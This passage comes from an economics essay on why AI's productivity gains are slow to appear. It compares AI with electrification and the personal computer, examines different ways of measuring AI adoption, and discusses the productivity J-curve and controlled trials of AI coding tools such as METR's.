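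David returned to the comparison ten years later in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). The paper reports that computers' share of the services American businesses got from their equipment rose from 0.56% in 1979 to 13.8% in 1990. David judged that computerisation in the late 1980s, when Solow made his remark, had reached about the same point as factory electrification at the start of the twentieth century, when a forecaster would also have found no productivity boom.

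### The S-shaped curve

Many technologies spread along an S-shaped curve. The increase is slow while few people use the technology, fastest around the halfway point, and slow again when only the reluctant remain. The logistic curve is the simplest version:

yearly increase in the share of users = r × share × (1 − share)

The parameter r sets how fast adoption spreads. If r is 0.2, a technology with a 5% share gains about one percentage point in the next year. At 50% it gains five points, and at 90% it gains 1.8.

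Extrapolating a logistic curve from the first few data points can overstate later adoption. On such a curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant rate, but in factory electrification the ratio of electric to other power grew 18-fold in the 1890s, 6.5-fold in the 1900s and about 3.5-fold in the 1910s. A forecaster in 1899 who expected the growth of the 1890s to continue would have predicted an electric share of 48% by 1909. The actual share was 25%.

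A technology's share of users also isn't its effect on output. That depends on three quantities:

effect on output per hour = adoption rate × intensity of use × gain per use

The adoption rate is the share of workers who use the technology at all. Intensity is the share of their working hours in which they use it, and gain per use is how much more they produce in those hours. The formula gives the total effect on the level of productivity. The effect on growth in a given year is only the increase in that total during the year.

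The effect is the product of the three quantities, so it stays small for longer than any one of them does. It is only an eighth of its final size when each quantity has reached half its final value, and about half when each has reached 80%. Electric motors supplied half of factory power by 1919, but group drive was still usual, so the gain per motor was low. In the 1920s the gain per motor rose while the number of motors was still growing.

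### Objections to the electricity comparison

Triplett doubted that electricity was a useful guide to computers, because the prices of the two behaved so differently. Computing power in 1998 cost less than one two-thousandth of what it had about 45 years earlier. By David's own account, electricity prices did not start falling until the fourth decade.

Triplett argued that computers spread in the opposite order to electric power. Mills beside streams kept their water wheels because water power remained cheaper there, so electricity first went to new uses, such as factories in other places. Computers became so cheap that they quickly replaced older calculating machines. Businesses therefore computerised their most valuable calculations early, and each later use was worth less than the one before. A forecaster who accepted this argument in 1998 had little reason to expect a late productivity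 surge like that of the 1920s.

David replied that the price of processing power was the wrong comparison, because newer and larger programs used up much of the extra speed. Daniel Sichel estimated that the price of computer services, including software, fell 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993. The real price of electric power fell 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, which David considered the comparable stage, then 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920.

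Triplett's two-thousandfold fall in price works out at about 15% a year, so the dispute is over whether computing got cheaper by 8% or 15% a year. Both rates are much faster than electricity's at the comparable stage, and Triplett had the stronger argument on prices. But David's argument depended on reorganisation, and offices could replace calculators with cheap computers without reorganising around them.

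*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) uses growth accounting to compare steam in Britain with electricity and information technology in the United States. Its results suggest that information technology's contribution to growth was already relatively large before 1995. If so, the early computer years were not a period of little measured productivity gain like the one before 1919, and Oliner and Sichel were right to blame unrealistic expectations.

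Drawing a timetable from one example is also a problem. Triplett quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr's warning that historical analogies "often mislead as much as they instruct". David and Wright give a second cause for the surge of the 1920s. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s the hourly wage of industrial workers had risen 50% to 70% relative to general prices. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think the combination of high wages and electrification made the decade extraordinary. If they are right, the length of the lag depended partly on immigration law, which nobody could have predicted by studying motors.

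The computer boom also came earlier than a literal reading of the electrification analogy implies. If computers in 1988 were where electrification had been in 1900, the productivity surge that followed 1919 would correspond to one after about 2007. The boom began in the mid-1990s and had ended by 2007. David never offered such a date, and he stressed that no automatic mechanism guaranteed a recovery. He was right that slow growth was unlikely to last. The electric motor's history makes a long delay plausible for a new technology, but forecasters can't use it to predict how long the delay will be.

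### Five ways of counting AI use

The available AI adoption figures count different things, and most count users or firms instead of the amount of work done with AI. No one measures AI's share of work as directly as the 1919 census measured horsepower.

| Measure | What counts | Denominator | Latest value | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | Firm used AI in any business function in the last two weeks | US firms with employees, each counted once | 24.6%, September–October 2026 | Low |
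| Worker survey | Worker used generative AI for the job in the past week | Employed Americans aged 18–64 | Nearly 40%, second quarter of 2026 | Somewhat high |
| Executive surveys | Executive reports that the organisation uses AI | Respondents' organisations, often large | Nearly 90%, May–June 2026 | High |
| Payment data | Firm paid for an AI product that month | US businesses in one payment company's records | 55.9%, September 2026 | Probably high |
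| Usage logs | Text produced by one AI company's product | That company's business customers | Up sevenfold, June 2025 to March 2026 | Growth overstated |

The Census Bureau surveys 1.2 million businesses in rotation, and about 20,000 answered each two-week round at the end of 2025. Until November 2025, it asked whether the business used AI "in producing goods or services", and it then changed that phrase to "in any of its business functions". According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), the reported rate rose immediately from about 10% to 17%. A company that used a chatbot to write advertisements or sort invoices could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

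The change showed that researchers had been wrong, in several papers, to take rates of 5% to 7% as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms. They had wondered why 35% to 40% of workers were using it anyway. Across Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production, which suggests how much the old wording missed. Applying that ratio to the American rate of early 2025 gives 34%, twice what the new question found. The St. Louis Fed economists think part of that gap remains because European firms choose from a list of eight specific technologies, which may remind them of uses that a single general question doesn't.

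A break like this also interrupts the trend. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that one Census economist who worked on the survey opposed the change for that reason. Some people had already misread the trend in the old series. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data in which AI use at large companies appeared to be falling. The programmer Simon Willison's updated chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) shows AI use rising steadily in the new series for firms of every size, reaching 40.7% among those with 250 or more employees.

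*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives the latest overall rate. The rate rose from 17.3% in the first survey with the new wording to 24.6% eleven months later, an increase of about two-fifths. Both figures are based on the same survey question.

Bick, Blandin and Deming run a quarterly online survey that asks employed adults, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" At the end of 2025, 41% said yes, and 35% had used it for work in the past week. Poleg, a writer who follows the series, puts weekly use at nearly four in ten for the second quarter of 2026. People who take online surveys may be more comfortable with new software than those who don't. The survey's yes-or-no question also counts someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as someone who uses it all day. Only 12% of workers in the late-2025 survey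 had used it every day in the past week.

A survey by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues gives a similar daily figure. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites its finding that 33% of those who used generative AI at work did so daily. Hartley's team found that 36% of workers were users, so daily users again made up about 12% of all workers. A Gallup survey from mid-2025 found 8%.

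Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of the firms used AI. In the United States, a November 2025 Atlanta Fed survey found that firms using AI employed 78% of workers. The highest figure comes from a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, which Benaich describes in *AI adoption in 2026*. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, but more than a third of respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

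These figures run high for two reasons. A large company counts as an adopter even if only one department uses AI. Allen adds that senior managers may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, though soon after ChatGPT's release, security worries may have led them to underreport it. He treats the Atlanta Fed's 78% as a good upper bound on the share of workers who have access to AI through their jobs.

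Ramp, which handles card payments and expenses for businesses, counts a firm as an adopter if it paid for any AI product during the month. Its index covers more than 85,000 businesses. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that the adoption rate had passed half by September 2026. Payment records avoid the errors that arise when survey respondents misremember or try to look good, but Ramp's customers are unlikely to be typical, since they chose a young technology company to manage their spending. The index also misses some AI use, including free chatbots, purchases on another card, and AI features in software a firm already had. A company with 500 employees and one subscription still counts as a full adopter.

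**Usage logs.** AI companies can see how much their customers use their products. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations. The number of tokens it generated rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among customers who had signed up by June 2025 it rose nearly fourfold, so the growth came from heavier use by existing customers as well as from new ones.

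Token counts overstate the growth in work done, however, because answers have been getting longer. If office answers lengthened at the 2.2-fold yearly rate that Korinek and McKelvey found for benchmark questions, the sevenfold rise in tokens over nine months would reflect about a fourfold rise in the number of answers, and about a twofold rise among existing customers. Logs from one company also can't show what share of firms use AI, since a business missing from OpenAI's list may use a competitor's product. Among the American public companies sampled, the customers were larger and spent more on research than other firms, so their habits may not spread to the rest.

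### Why the same economy gives such different answers

Most of the disagreement comes from how each measure weights large and small firms. According to Allen, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ about 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% and employ 56%. A count of firms therefore mostly covers small ones, while a sample of workers comes mostly from large ones.

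Suppose an economy has 100 firms and 1,000 workers, with 99 shops that employ five people each and one company that employs 505. If the company and 19 of the shops use AI, then 20% of firms use it, but those firms employ 60% of workers.

- A survey of firms finds 20% adoption, because 20 of 100 firms use AI.
- Weighting the firms by employment gives 60%, because those 20 firms employ 600 people.
- If half the staff at these firms use AI themselves, a survey of workers finds 30%.

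All three figures are correct, and the gap between the first two is the one that appears in real data. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when the same answers are weighted by employment.

None of the three percentages is close to the effect on output. Suppose the 300 users each use AI for two hours of a 40-hour week. That is 600 hours out of 40,000, or 1.5%. If AI shortens those tasks by a quarter, it saves 150 hours, so the same output takes about 0.4% fewer hours. Productivity is then about 0.4% higher than it would be without AI, even though 60% of people work for a firm that uses it. If that gain took three years, AI added a little over a tenth of a percentage point to productivity growth each year, which is too little for an economist to notice in the national total.

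If the same 300 workers used AI for half the week, with the same saving per task, output per hour would be about 4% higher. The adoption rate would still be 20%, 30% or 60%, so a forecaster who looked only at adoption would miss a tenfold increase in the effect.

### How many hours AI touches

Real workers use AI somewhat more than those in the example. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026) cites an estimate by Bick and colleagues that the share of American work hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. The executives in the Yotzov survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or just under 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten had so far seen no effect on their firms' productivity.

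The Economist used these hours to estimate AI's contribution to growth. The share of hours rose by 1.6 percentage points, and a review of studies in real workplaces found average gains of 15% to 30% where people used AI. Multiplying the two gives 0.24 to 0.48 points, which The Economist rounds to a boost of 0.25 to 0.5 points over the past year.

Estimates based on workers' own reports are slightly higher. Bick and colleagues ask users how much time AI saved them and express it as a share of all work hours, including those of people who don't use AI. Their FRED series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, rises from 1.62% in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.16% a year later. If workers had turned all the extra time saved into output, it would have added about 0.55 percentage points to productivity growth over that year.

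Both estimates are best treated as upper bounds. The Economist calls its calculation "almost certainly too generous", because it assumes that workers use all the saved time productively and that the quality of their work does not fall. Some of the saved time probably goes into longer breaks, and some into checking the AI's mistakes. The reported savings also look high relative to how much people used AI. Saving 1.8% of all hours in mid-2025 by using AI in 5.7% of them implies a saving of nearly a third of the hours in which AI was used, a little above the top of the range in the workplace studies.

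Even so, the ceiling is far above economists' task-based forecasts. It is about eight times Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year, and Arnon's model had AI adding only 0.01 points in 2025. Either workers overstate what they save, or much of the saving has not raised output, or the models are too pessimistic. The national figures can't show which explanation is right, because the whole effect in dispute is no larger than some early revisions to a year's growth.

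The hours workers spend using AI may also become a worse measure of intensity. This measure suits chatbots, which workers use while sitting at the screen. But an AI agent might work for several hours and take up only ten minutes of an employee's day, and a survey of hours would record only the ten minutes. Chatterji and colleagues report that ordinary chat still produced the great majority of enterprise output up to March 2026, so this probably made little difference to the figures above, but it could matter a good deal for later ones.

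What AI can do in a job does not reliably predict whether people use it there. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a summary of Bick and colleagues' latest results, concludes that understanding why some workers adopt AI and others do not may be as important as understanding what work it can do. Forecasts that start from a list of tasks AI could perform either leave out adoption or, as Acemoglu does, make an assumption about it.

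### AI and the personal computer

Bick and colleagues compared the spread of generative AI with that of earlier technologies, counting from the first mass-market product in each case. By late 2024, generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the personal computer had, and its overall adoption, including use at home, had been faster than that of either the PC or the internet. Early adoption also followed similar patterns by education and occupation.

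An employer in the 1980s had to buy a PC for each desk and teach people to use it, while a worker in 2023 could try a chatbot for free on an existing computer. AI adoption at work still only matched PC adoption, which suggests that the cost of equipment wasn't the main thing holding people back. Adopters in 2024 had also committed much less than adopters in 1984. A firm that had paid for a PC had a strong reason to find work for it, but a free trial gives no such reason. The same adoption rate is therefore weaker evidence of serious use for AI than it was for the PC.

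Devine's figures for factories measure how intensively they used electric motors, as a share of total power. A factory with one small motor and a large steam engine added very little to the total. The closest AI equivalent is the share of work hours spent using AI, which was 5.7% in mid-2025, rather than the share of workers who use it (41%) or of firms that pay for it (55.9%). Electricity's share of factory power passed 5% around 1899, twenty years before manufacturing productivity began to grow rapidly.

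Past lags vary too much to show that AI's gains are twenty years away. About 14 years passed between IBM's PC of 1981 and the start of the computer boom, and the same lag from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 leads to about 2036. The 37 years from Edison's first power station to the surge after 1919 lead to about 2059. Economists regard the two cases as closely related, yet the dates they imply are more than two decades apart. AI also differs from both in ways that could shorten the wait, since its price has been falling far faster and its abilities are improving as it spreads. Allen's data also show that firms' short-term plans have been fairly accurate so far. Early in 2025 about 9% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that many did. Forecasts of AI's gains need to look much further ahead than six months, but a sharp rise in firms' plans, together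 with a rising share of hours, would be an earlier sign of a national effect than anything in the productivity statistics.

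## Complementary investment and the productivity J-curve

Complementary investment is the spending on reorganisation, training and software that a new technology needs before it yields a return. It creates intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form, such as software, redesigned processes and staff know-how. An insurer that reorganised around computers, for example, mostly rewrote procedures, retrained staff and paid consultants, whereas a factory that rebuilt around electric motors put up a new building, which statisticians could count. The US national accounts now count software and research as investment, but they still treat most other intangible spending as a running cost.

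If firms build a lot of unmeasured capital, productivity looks too low while they build it and too high once they use it. The best evidence that such capital exists comes from studies of individual firms when businesses were adopting computers.

### Returns over one year and over seven

In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) used data on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. They calculated each firm's TFP growth without attributing any output growth to computers, then tested whether TFP grew faster at firms that added computers faster. They repeated the test, measuring growth over periods of different lengths.

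A firm that has bought the right number of computers should get about a dollar of extra output for each extra dollar a year it spends on owning them. The firms seemed to get roughly that return over one year and up to five times as much over five to seven years. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's 2000 draft, which used 600 firms, put the seven-year return at two to five times the one-year return.

Their explanation is that firms reorganise slowly. In the first year a firm has only the machines, and a few years later it has also changed how people work. They cite a study of a wholesaler that began tracking its stock by computer and then changed how it handled inventory. Its TFP grew more than 9% a quarter. It held far less stock of each product but carried more products, so its total stock barely changed. Anyone who looked only at total stock would have missed much of the gain.

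If firms earn an ordinary return on everything they buy, but get $5 of output for each $1 of computer cost, then about $4 of that output pays for something else the firm built alongside the computers.

Measurement error may explain part of the pattern. Records of how many computers a firm owns contain errors. Over one year, these errors are large compared with the true change, which pushes the estimated return towards zero. Over seven years, the true change is much larger, so the errors matter less. The estimated return would therefore rise with the length of the period even if no firm had reorganised anything. Firms that expect to grow may also buy more computers, a problem Brynjolfsson and Hitt tried to remove with several statistical methods. Triplett also pointed out that a large firm's gain may be a rival's loss.

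Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded in their review *Beyond Computation* (2000) that the link between computers and productivity appeared in firms well before it appeared in the national figures. A forecaster in 1995 could have learned more about computers' effect on productivity from data on a few hundred firms than from those figures.

### Reorganisation and skills

Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, tested whether information technology, a reorganised workplace, and new products and services are complements, meaning that each is worth more when a firm has the others. They found that firms with more of one also had more of the others, and that firms that combined them were more productive. Firms that adopted these innovations also tended to use more skilled workers.

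The 1999 version by Bresnahan and colleagues describes a new workplace in which line workers had broader responsibilities, managers delegated more decisions, and more teams managed themselves. Managers in their survey also believed that information technology raised the skill and autonomy their workers needed.

When a technology depends on complements like these, a firm that adopts only part of the package can underestimate its value. Suppose computers alone raise a firm's output by 1%, self-managing teams alone raise it by 1%, and the two together raise it by 6%. A firm that adopts only computers gets a sixth of the possible gain and may reasonably conclude that computers are overrated. The firm data can't prove that the combination caused the gains, because firms with unusually good managers might adopt the whole package and be more productive anyway.

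### How the J-curve arises

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson added uncounted complementary investment to growth accounting. Measured productivity first understates and later overstates true productivity, so a chart of the error over time dips and then rises, roughly like the letter J.

Call the uncounted spending hidden investment and the intangible capital it builds hidden capital. A firm's full output is the goods it sells plus its hidden investment. Its full inputs are labour, recorded capital and hidden capital. The growth of measured output is therefore:

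growth of measured output = contribution of labour and recorded capital + contribution of hidden capital − contribution of hidden investment + true TFP growth

Hidden investment enters with a minus sign because staff who are redesigning a process aren't making goods for sale. Statisticians subtract only the contribution of labour and recorded capital, and call everything left over TFP. The error is:

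measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (hidden capital's share × growth of hidden capital) − (hidden investment's share × growth of hidden investment)

The two shares are the dollar income from hidden capital and the dollar value of hidden investment, each divided by measured output. The formula comes from an earlier chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019).

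For their estimates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2018 draft gives both terms the same weight, which simplifies the error to:

hidden dollars per recorded dollar × recorded investment's share of output × (growth of capital − growth of investment)

The error in measured productivity growth is zero when investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate, no matter how much hidden capital firms own. Hidden capital distorts the measure only when firms are building it unusually fast or unusually slowly.

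### An example over six years

Suppose an economy has a fixed number of working hours and machines and can make $1,000 of goods a year. In year 1, firms start taking some staff off production to redesign their work, which builds hidden capital. Each $100 of this capital adds $20 of goods a year from the following year on, and it never wears out. Nobody discovers a better technique, so true TFP doesn't change.

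| Year | Hidden investment ($) | Hidden capital at start of year ($) | Extra goods from hidden capital ($) | Measured output ($) | Measured growth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | – |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 980 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 4 | 964 | −1.6 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 12 | 972 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 120 | 24 | 1,024 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 0 | 120 | 24 | 1,024 | 0.0 |

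Because hours and machines are constant, all measured growth counts as TFP growth, and all of it is error. In year 2, hidden investment rises by $20 and the extra goods from hidden capital rise by $4, so measured output falls by $16, or 1.6%. In year 4, hidden investment falls by $20 and the extra goods rise by $8, so measured output rises by $28, or 2.9%.

A forecaster in year 2 would see two years of decline and might blame the new technology. Measured growth turns positive in year 3, when hidden investment is at its peak but has stopped growing. A forecaster in year 5 would see two years of growth above 2% and might project that growth for a decade, just before it stopped. If hidden capital did wear out, firms would have to keep replacing it, but the measurement error would still disappear once the stock and the yearly spending stabilized.

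### Estimates for research, software and computers

Hidden investment does not appear in the accounts, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from share prices. Suppose two firms are identical except that one has $1 million more recorded research capital and is worth $3 million more. The model treats the remaining $2 million as the value of hidden capital built alongside the research.

The 2018 draft of "The Productivity J-Curve" compared companies' market value with their assets, using about 665,000 yearly observations of public companies from 1961 to 2017. A dollar of ordinary assets added almost exactly a dollar to a company's value, and a dollar of research capital added about two to three dollars. The draft had no similar company data on software and hardware, so it assumed that each recorded dollar of these added $10 of market value. That is a little below the $12 that an earlier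 study by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang found for computers.

| Type of investment | Adjusted TFP level compared with official | Error in official TFP growth, late 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Almost the same | Close to zero |
| Software | 18.2% higher | 0.86 points too low |
| Computer hardware | 4.4% higher | About 0.2 points too high |

Companies build up a lot of hidden capital alongside their research, but they have increased research spending steadily for decades, so the two terms of the formula cancel out. Software investment was still growing faster than the stock of software. Hardware investment had slowed, so official figures had begun to overstate growth, as they do in years 3 to 5 of the example.

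The published 2021 paper estimates that, after adjusting for hardware and software, TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. The draft's estimate, which also included research, was 22%. Syverson's 2022 slides, *The Productivity J-Curve*, attribute 12.4% to software and treat the first half of the hardware curve as over. If the whole 15.9% had built up since 1990, official TFP growth would have been about half a percentage point a year too low.

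### Hidden investment in the boom and the slump

These estimates do little to explain the weak figures that prompted Solow's remark. In the 2018 draft, the error from hardware becomes noticeable only in the 1990s, after Solow wrote. The error from software also starts in the 1990s, and by the end of the decade it lowers measured annual growth by about 1.6 percentage points.

Hidden investment therefore took more away from measured growth in the boom than in the slump that followed.

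| Period | Official TFP growth (% a year) | Adjusted TFP growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 1.63 | 2.53 |
| 2005–17 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Slowdown (points) | 1.23 | 1.68 |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that adjusting for hidden investment raises growth in both periods but deepens the slowdown. They note that this result assumes the ratio of hidden to recorded investment stayed constant. If firms needed more reorganisation per dollar of software after 2004, the adjusted slowdown would be smaller.

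Oliner and colleagues reached a similar result in 2007 with a different method. Adding hidden capital made the gains of 1995–2000 look larger than in the official data and the gains after 2000 look smaller. It also suggested that hidden investment had been sluggish since 2000, which they thought could hold back later growth if such investment was "seed corn for future productivity gains". Productivity growth did slow, so the adjustment was useful as a warning in this case, even though their central projection was still too high.

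### How much AI investment could be hidden

The 2018 draft also applied the idea to AI. US GDP growth had fallen from 2.72% a year in 2000–07 to 2.17% in 2010–17, a drop of 0.55 points, which was equivalent to $107 billion of 2017 GDP. Companies had recorded AI investment of $26 billion to $39 billion in 2016. To explain the whole slowdown, each dollar of recorded investment would have needed to come with between $2.70 and $4.10 of unrecorded investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought that plausible for 2017 but not for the years before.

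This calculation is too generous, because in their formula hidden investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising. A constant $107 billion a year would lower measured output once, without affecting its growth after that. To take 0.55 points off growth in each of eight years, hidden investment would have had to rise by 0.55% of GDP every year. It would have reached about $850 billion by 2017, more than twenty times the recorded AI investment.

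The same reasoning gives a rough size for the error in more recent years. Bick and colleagues estimate that the share of work hours involving generative AI rose by 1.6 percentage points between late 2024 and mid-2025. Labour earns roughly 60% of income. If workers had spent all those extra hours on learning and redesign instead of their usual output, hidden investment would have risen by about 1% of GDP, and measured growth would have been about one percentage point too low. If they had spent a quarter of the hours that way, the error would have been about a quarter of a point. Redesign work that people do without AI tools would add to this.

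Data centre spending is a poor guide to the amount of hidden spending. Carollo and colleagues report a sharp climb in data centre investment while most firms use AI lightly or not at all. In the 1990s, the company that bought the computers was usually the one that had to reorganise. A cloud company records its investment when it buys chips to rent out, but the hidden spending happens later at its customers, if they reorganise at all. Multiplying data centre spending by the $10 ratio for computers would greatly exaggerate what is missing from the figures now.

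### Early losses at firms that adopt AI

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is among the recent studies that look for the dip directly. It uses data on AI in American manufacturing for 2017 and 2021, collected with the Census Bureau, and finds that industrial AI reduced productivity and profitability at first, with gains coming later. Adopters held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. The Census Bureau's summary of the paper adds that the losses were unevenly spread.

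In a December 2025 version of their paper, McElheran and colleagues attribute the losses to costly adjustment, "not just mismeasurement". This J-curve differs from the one in the table above, where staff who stop making goods are building something of equal value and only the statistics are wrong. When half-finished goods pile up on a factory floor, the plant suffers a real loss that it may not recover.

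Data on the later gains can also mislead. Early adopters that survived the initial losses grew faster on average, but that average leaves out those that closed. If ten plants with equal output adopt AI, three close, and the other seven grow by 20%, the ten plants together produce 16% less than before.

*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI, which makes it less likely that the dip arose because struggling plants turned to AI. A plant's size, its use of cloud computing and how systematically it managed production did predict adoption. Only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021, and the rate was far lower when weighted by intensity of use. If the adopters made a quarter of manufacturing output and lost 5% of it, the result would be a one-time fall of about 0.1% in national output,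 because manufacturing is about a tenth of the American economy. Even if the dip is real at the plants, it may explain almost nothing about the national figures.

The plants in these data adopted AI before ChatGPT existed. Chen and Stratton (2026) studied newer tools in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. They compared firms that had adopted AI coding assistants and agents with firms that had not yet done so. Both kinds of tool made coding more productive, but only part of the gain reached software output. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, where colleagues check a change before accepting it. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

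Chen and Stratton's result resembles the early electric factory more than a J-curve. Firms sped up one step and left the next unchanged. A company that redesigned its reviews might get the rest of the gain, and the time spent on the redesign would be unmeasured investment. But the study gives no evidence that firms are making that investment.

Not every study finds an initial productivity loss. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) reports early productivity gains from AI that creates organisation capital, the know-how built into a firm's routines. If AI can help write down procedures and train staff, the initial productivity dip could be shorter than it was for computers.

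### Share prices as evidence

The size of the estimated J-curve depends on treating a company's market value as a fair measure of what it owns. Investors may be paying for market power, which lets a company charge high prices without any hidden capital, or they may be too optimistic. In the 2018 draft, the estimated value of a dollar of research capital varied considerably from year to year, along with share prices in general. Well-managed companies may also buy more computers and be worth more for other reasons, in which case the method would attribute the value of good management to the computers.

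The direction of the adjustment is well supported, but its size is not, because it depends heavily on the estimated market value per recorded dollar. The estimate for computers was about $12, with a standard error of about $4, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $4 to $20. If each recorded dollar corresponds to $10 of market value, $9 is hidden. If it corresponds to $5, only $4 is hidden, so the error in each year's growth is less than half as large, and the 18.2% gap for software shrinks to roughly 8%.

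Brynjolfsson and colleagues can answer that the firm studies support the same conclusion without using share prices. Those studies find that returns grow with time and that workplaces change along with the computers, as one would expect if firms were building something the accounts leave out. This is a good reply to the charge that hidden capital is imaginary, but it doesn't settle whether there are four or nine hidden dollars for every recorded one.

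### When the rise has to come

People can also use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing year, since they can attribute weak productivity to continuing investment and strong productivity to the returns on earlier investment. The historical examples in the 2018 draft don't usefully limit how long the gains should take. Reorganising factories around electricity took a generation, Solow was writing about two decades into the computer era, and Britain's industrial revolution included half a century of investment and stagnant wages. Someone who expected transformative gains from AI in 2030 could appeal to one of these examples until about 2070.

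The J-curve model does not excuse every period of weak productivity growth. The measurement error depends on how fast investment is growing relative to the capital stock, and the national accounts record a good part of both. When recorded investment in a technology is flat or falling, hidden investment in it is unlikely to be growing fast, so it cannot explain weak productivity growth. The paper presenting the model also reports the unwelcome result that it does not explain away the slowdown after 2004.

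The most direct evidence against the J-curve explanation for AI would be a slowdown in AI investment with no pickup in measured productivity. By the formula, measured TFP growth should exceed true growth once hidden investment grows more slowly than the hidden stock. If measured growth stayed weak for several years after that point, hidden investment would be a poor explanation for the weakness.

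A second test would use share prices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that a technology that generates no significant intangible capital isn't general-purpose. If a dollar of recorded AI capital added only about a dollar to the value of the company that owned it, there would be little hidden intangible capital to draw on later. But in a stock-market boom, this test would tend to indicate hidden capital even if firms had built none.

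Comparing firms over time is more reliable. The returns to computers grew over five to seven years, so companies that seriously adopted generative AI in 2023 should be clearly ahead of similar companies by 2028 to 2030, in a comparison that includes companies that failed. If they are not ahead, it will be hard to argue that they spent those years building something valuable.

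## AI in the productivity record of 2025 and 2026

Nobody can yet compare firms five to seven years after they adopted generative AI, so researchers have run shorter trials and surveys. National statistics now extend through the third quarter of 2026. Most trials find productivity gains on individual tasks. The gains are smaller in measures closer to finished output, and economists disagree about whether they show up in the national figures.

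### Trials of single tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran the most debated trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each that they wanted to do, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's early-2025 models.

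The developers took 19% longer to finish jobs with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists had predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts a cut of 38%. Even afterwards, the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

Sixteen programmers in large, mature projects with strict quality standards are an unusual group, and Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from them. But the gap between the programmers' impressions and their measured speed casts doubt on estimates based on workers' own reports of time saved, such as those by Bick and colleagues. If experienced people can think AI saved them time when it slowed them down, a reported saving of 2% of all hours is weak evidence of the size of the true saving.

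The size of the slowdown depends on the averaging method. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds support for both "19% slower" and "24% more hours". Suppose a one-hour job still takes an hour with AI, but a four-hour job takes six. The geometric mean of the two changes is a 22% increase, but total hours rise 40%, from five to seven. National productivity depends on total hours. With a stricter method for small samples, the reanalysis gives a range of −0.2% to +41.6% for the 19% figure, which barely includes zero.

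Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated its earlier experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first study took 18% less time with AI, or about 22% more output per hour. The 47 new developers took 4% less time. The confidence intervals for the change in time both include zero (−38% to +9% for returning developers and −15% to +9% for new ones).

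METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away. This kind of trial gets harder to run as the tools improve, because the people who gain most from them are the least willing to work without them.

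Self-reports have meanwhile become more optimistic. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work worth 1.3 times as much in March 2025 and twice as much in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

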